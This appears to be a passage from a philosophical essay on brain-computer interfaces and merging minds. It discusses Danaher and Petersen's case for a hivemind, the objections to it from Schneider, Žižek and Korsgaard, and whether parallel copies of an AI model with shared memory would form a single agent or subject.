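Animal experiments have used implanted electrodes. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, had two or three monkeys steer one virtual arm together. In one version, one monkey moved it left and right while another moved it up and down. With long training, activity in the monkeys' brains became more strongly correlated. The equipment recorded signals from the brains but sent none back, so the monkeys could have become coordinated by practising the same task together, as rowers do, rather than by beginning to merge. In another experiment that Jiang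 and colleagues describe, researchers did send signals into the brains of linked rats and used the group to solve a weather forecasting problem. The rats did not know that they were forecasting the weather or working together.

Implants in people are much faster than electrodes on the scalp. In 2023 Francis Willett and his colleagues reported on a woman with motor neurone disease whose implant turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. It got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2025 Erin Kunz and her colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. These results matter a great deal to people who cannot speak, but talking is still faster and more accurate for those who can.

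These implants also carry information in only one direction, from the brain to a computer. At present, the practical way to share the thought with someone else is to show them the text. To transfer it directly, engineers would have to write it into a second brain, and no two brains store knowledge in quite the same pattern of connections.

### When two brains might be one mind

The human brain already contains the kind of link that merging two minds would need. The corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, connects the two hemispheres. When surgeons cut it to treat severe epilepsy, the hemispheres can act separately in some tests. A patient may say she saw nothing while her left hand picks out the object shown to her right hemisphere. Philosophers disagree about whether she has two minds, but the case suggests that having one mind depends on how well the parts of a brain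 are connected.

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* cites the philosopher Paul Churchland's suggestion that hemispheres in different people might learn to communicate in the same way. The nearest natural example may be Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads and a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels, but the twins still have different tastes and quarrel. If the reports are accurate, two people can share some experiences without becoming one person.

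Danaher and Petersen distinguish two ways in which a group can be unified. It has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, goals and deliberation, as those of a well-run company do for a while. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that they share experiences, such as seeing the same thing through the same eyes. A hivemind in the broad sense is a larger agent formed by individuals who continue to exist. In the narrow sense, the individuals dissolve into it irreversibly.

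They think even a narrow hivemind might be good to join. It would allow complete intimacy, solve problems too hard for individuals, and remove the selfishness that comes from being a separate person. It might also offer a longer life, just as companies can outlive their founders.

Some of these benefits don't require a merger. Danaher and Petersen's evidence about problem-solving concerns teams whose members have separate experiences, so it supports better cooperation rather than shared sensations. The promise of a longer life is harder to accept. A company can outlive its founder without prolonging the founder's life, and a hivemind may likewise last for a thousand years without prolonging the life of a woman who dissolves into it.

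Schneider presses this objection in *Artificial You* (2019). She imagines a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements, including a "Hive Mind" chip that lets customers experience the innermost thoughts of people they love. She worries that a customer who buys enough enhancements may cease to exist, and that somebody else will walk out of the shop. Whether this happens depends on which theory of personal identity is true, and the customer doesn't know which one is. In a hivemind, several people would continue as one, the reverse of fission, so at most one of them could be identical to the result.

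Danaher and Petersen largely concede the point about the narrow hivemind. They compare joining it to voluntary euthanasia, but add that some parts of the person would continue in the larger mind. They conclude that people should be free to consent to it, and that trying milder forms first would be wise. This is a reasonable answer to whether joining should be legal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to join to keep pace with AI++, because on this account she would not survive joining.

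Slavoj Žižek raises a different objection in *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020). He argues, roughly, that being a subject depends on a distance between one's inner life and the outside world, and that sharing thoughts directly would threaten that distance. For example, a man can think of an insult and decide not to say it, and his decision is part of who he is. If his colleagues received the insult as soon as it occurred to him, he would lose that choice.

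Kunz and her colleagues encountered a small version of this problem when they found that they could sometimes detect numbers that people were counting silently, without having been asked to say them. They then tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of an unusual password, which the system recognized more than 98% of the time. Danaher and Petersen likewise imagine an implant that sends a message only when its user tells it to, with encryption for privacy and settings for who may message her and when. Such controls would answer Žižek as long as separate people still existed to operate them.

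A complete merger of minds would leave no other person to keep a secret from. Danaher and Petersen doubt that separateness is essential to intimacy, since people who want to be close try to remove the barriers between them. But many of the things people value in a relationship, such as forgiving each other, need two people.

Danaher and Petersen also consider an objection from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that people must see themselves as individuals for practical reasons. Each person has one body, which can't walk in two directions at once, so people must turn their conflicting wishes into a single plan. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could weaken this need, and Korsgaard allows that it might. Her argument also suggests what might push a group towards becoming a single agent.

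### A population of AI agents

AI agents can already exchange messages much faster than people. AI laboratories run many of them in parallel, often copies of the same model, each working on a different part of a problem. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff discussed something like this in 1985, a "population explosion" of artificial researchers working on AI.

A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to approach problems in the same way. But they are not a single mind, because each works from its own record of instructions, results and notes. If one copy discovers that a data file is corrupt, the others will go on using the file until they receive a message about it. Running the copies on the same machine doesn't unite them, since a single chip often processes requests from many unrelated users at once without passing any information between them.

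Engineers could give the agents more rational unity by providing a common memory that every agent consulted before acting and accepted automatically, as Otto does with his notebook. The agents would also need a way to settle disagreements, so that the group didn't act both on the belief that the file was corrupt and on the belief that it was fine. Following Korsgaard's point about bodies, engineers could also let the agents act only through a single channel, such as one robot or one bank account, so that they had to agree on a plan before doing anything. With all this in place, it would be fair to call the group one agent, in the sense that a company is one.

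The group might still not be a single subject. If the agents have no experiences, there are none to unite. If they do, a shared memory would let one agent learn what another had recorded, much as a person can read a colleague's diary without having the colleague's experiences. On integrated information theory, whether the agents formed one subject would depend on the physical connections in the hardware, not on the messages between them. On other theories, it would depend on how closely the agents' processing was linked, but none gives a threshold at which two subjects become one. A laboratory that only wants research done doesn't need to find out, since separate agents can share their results.
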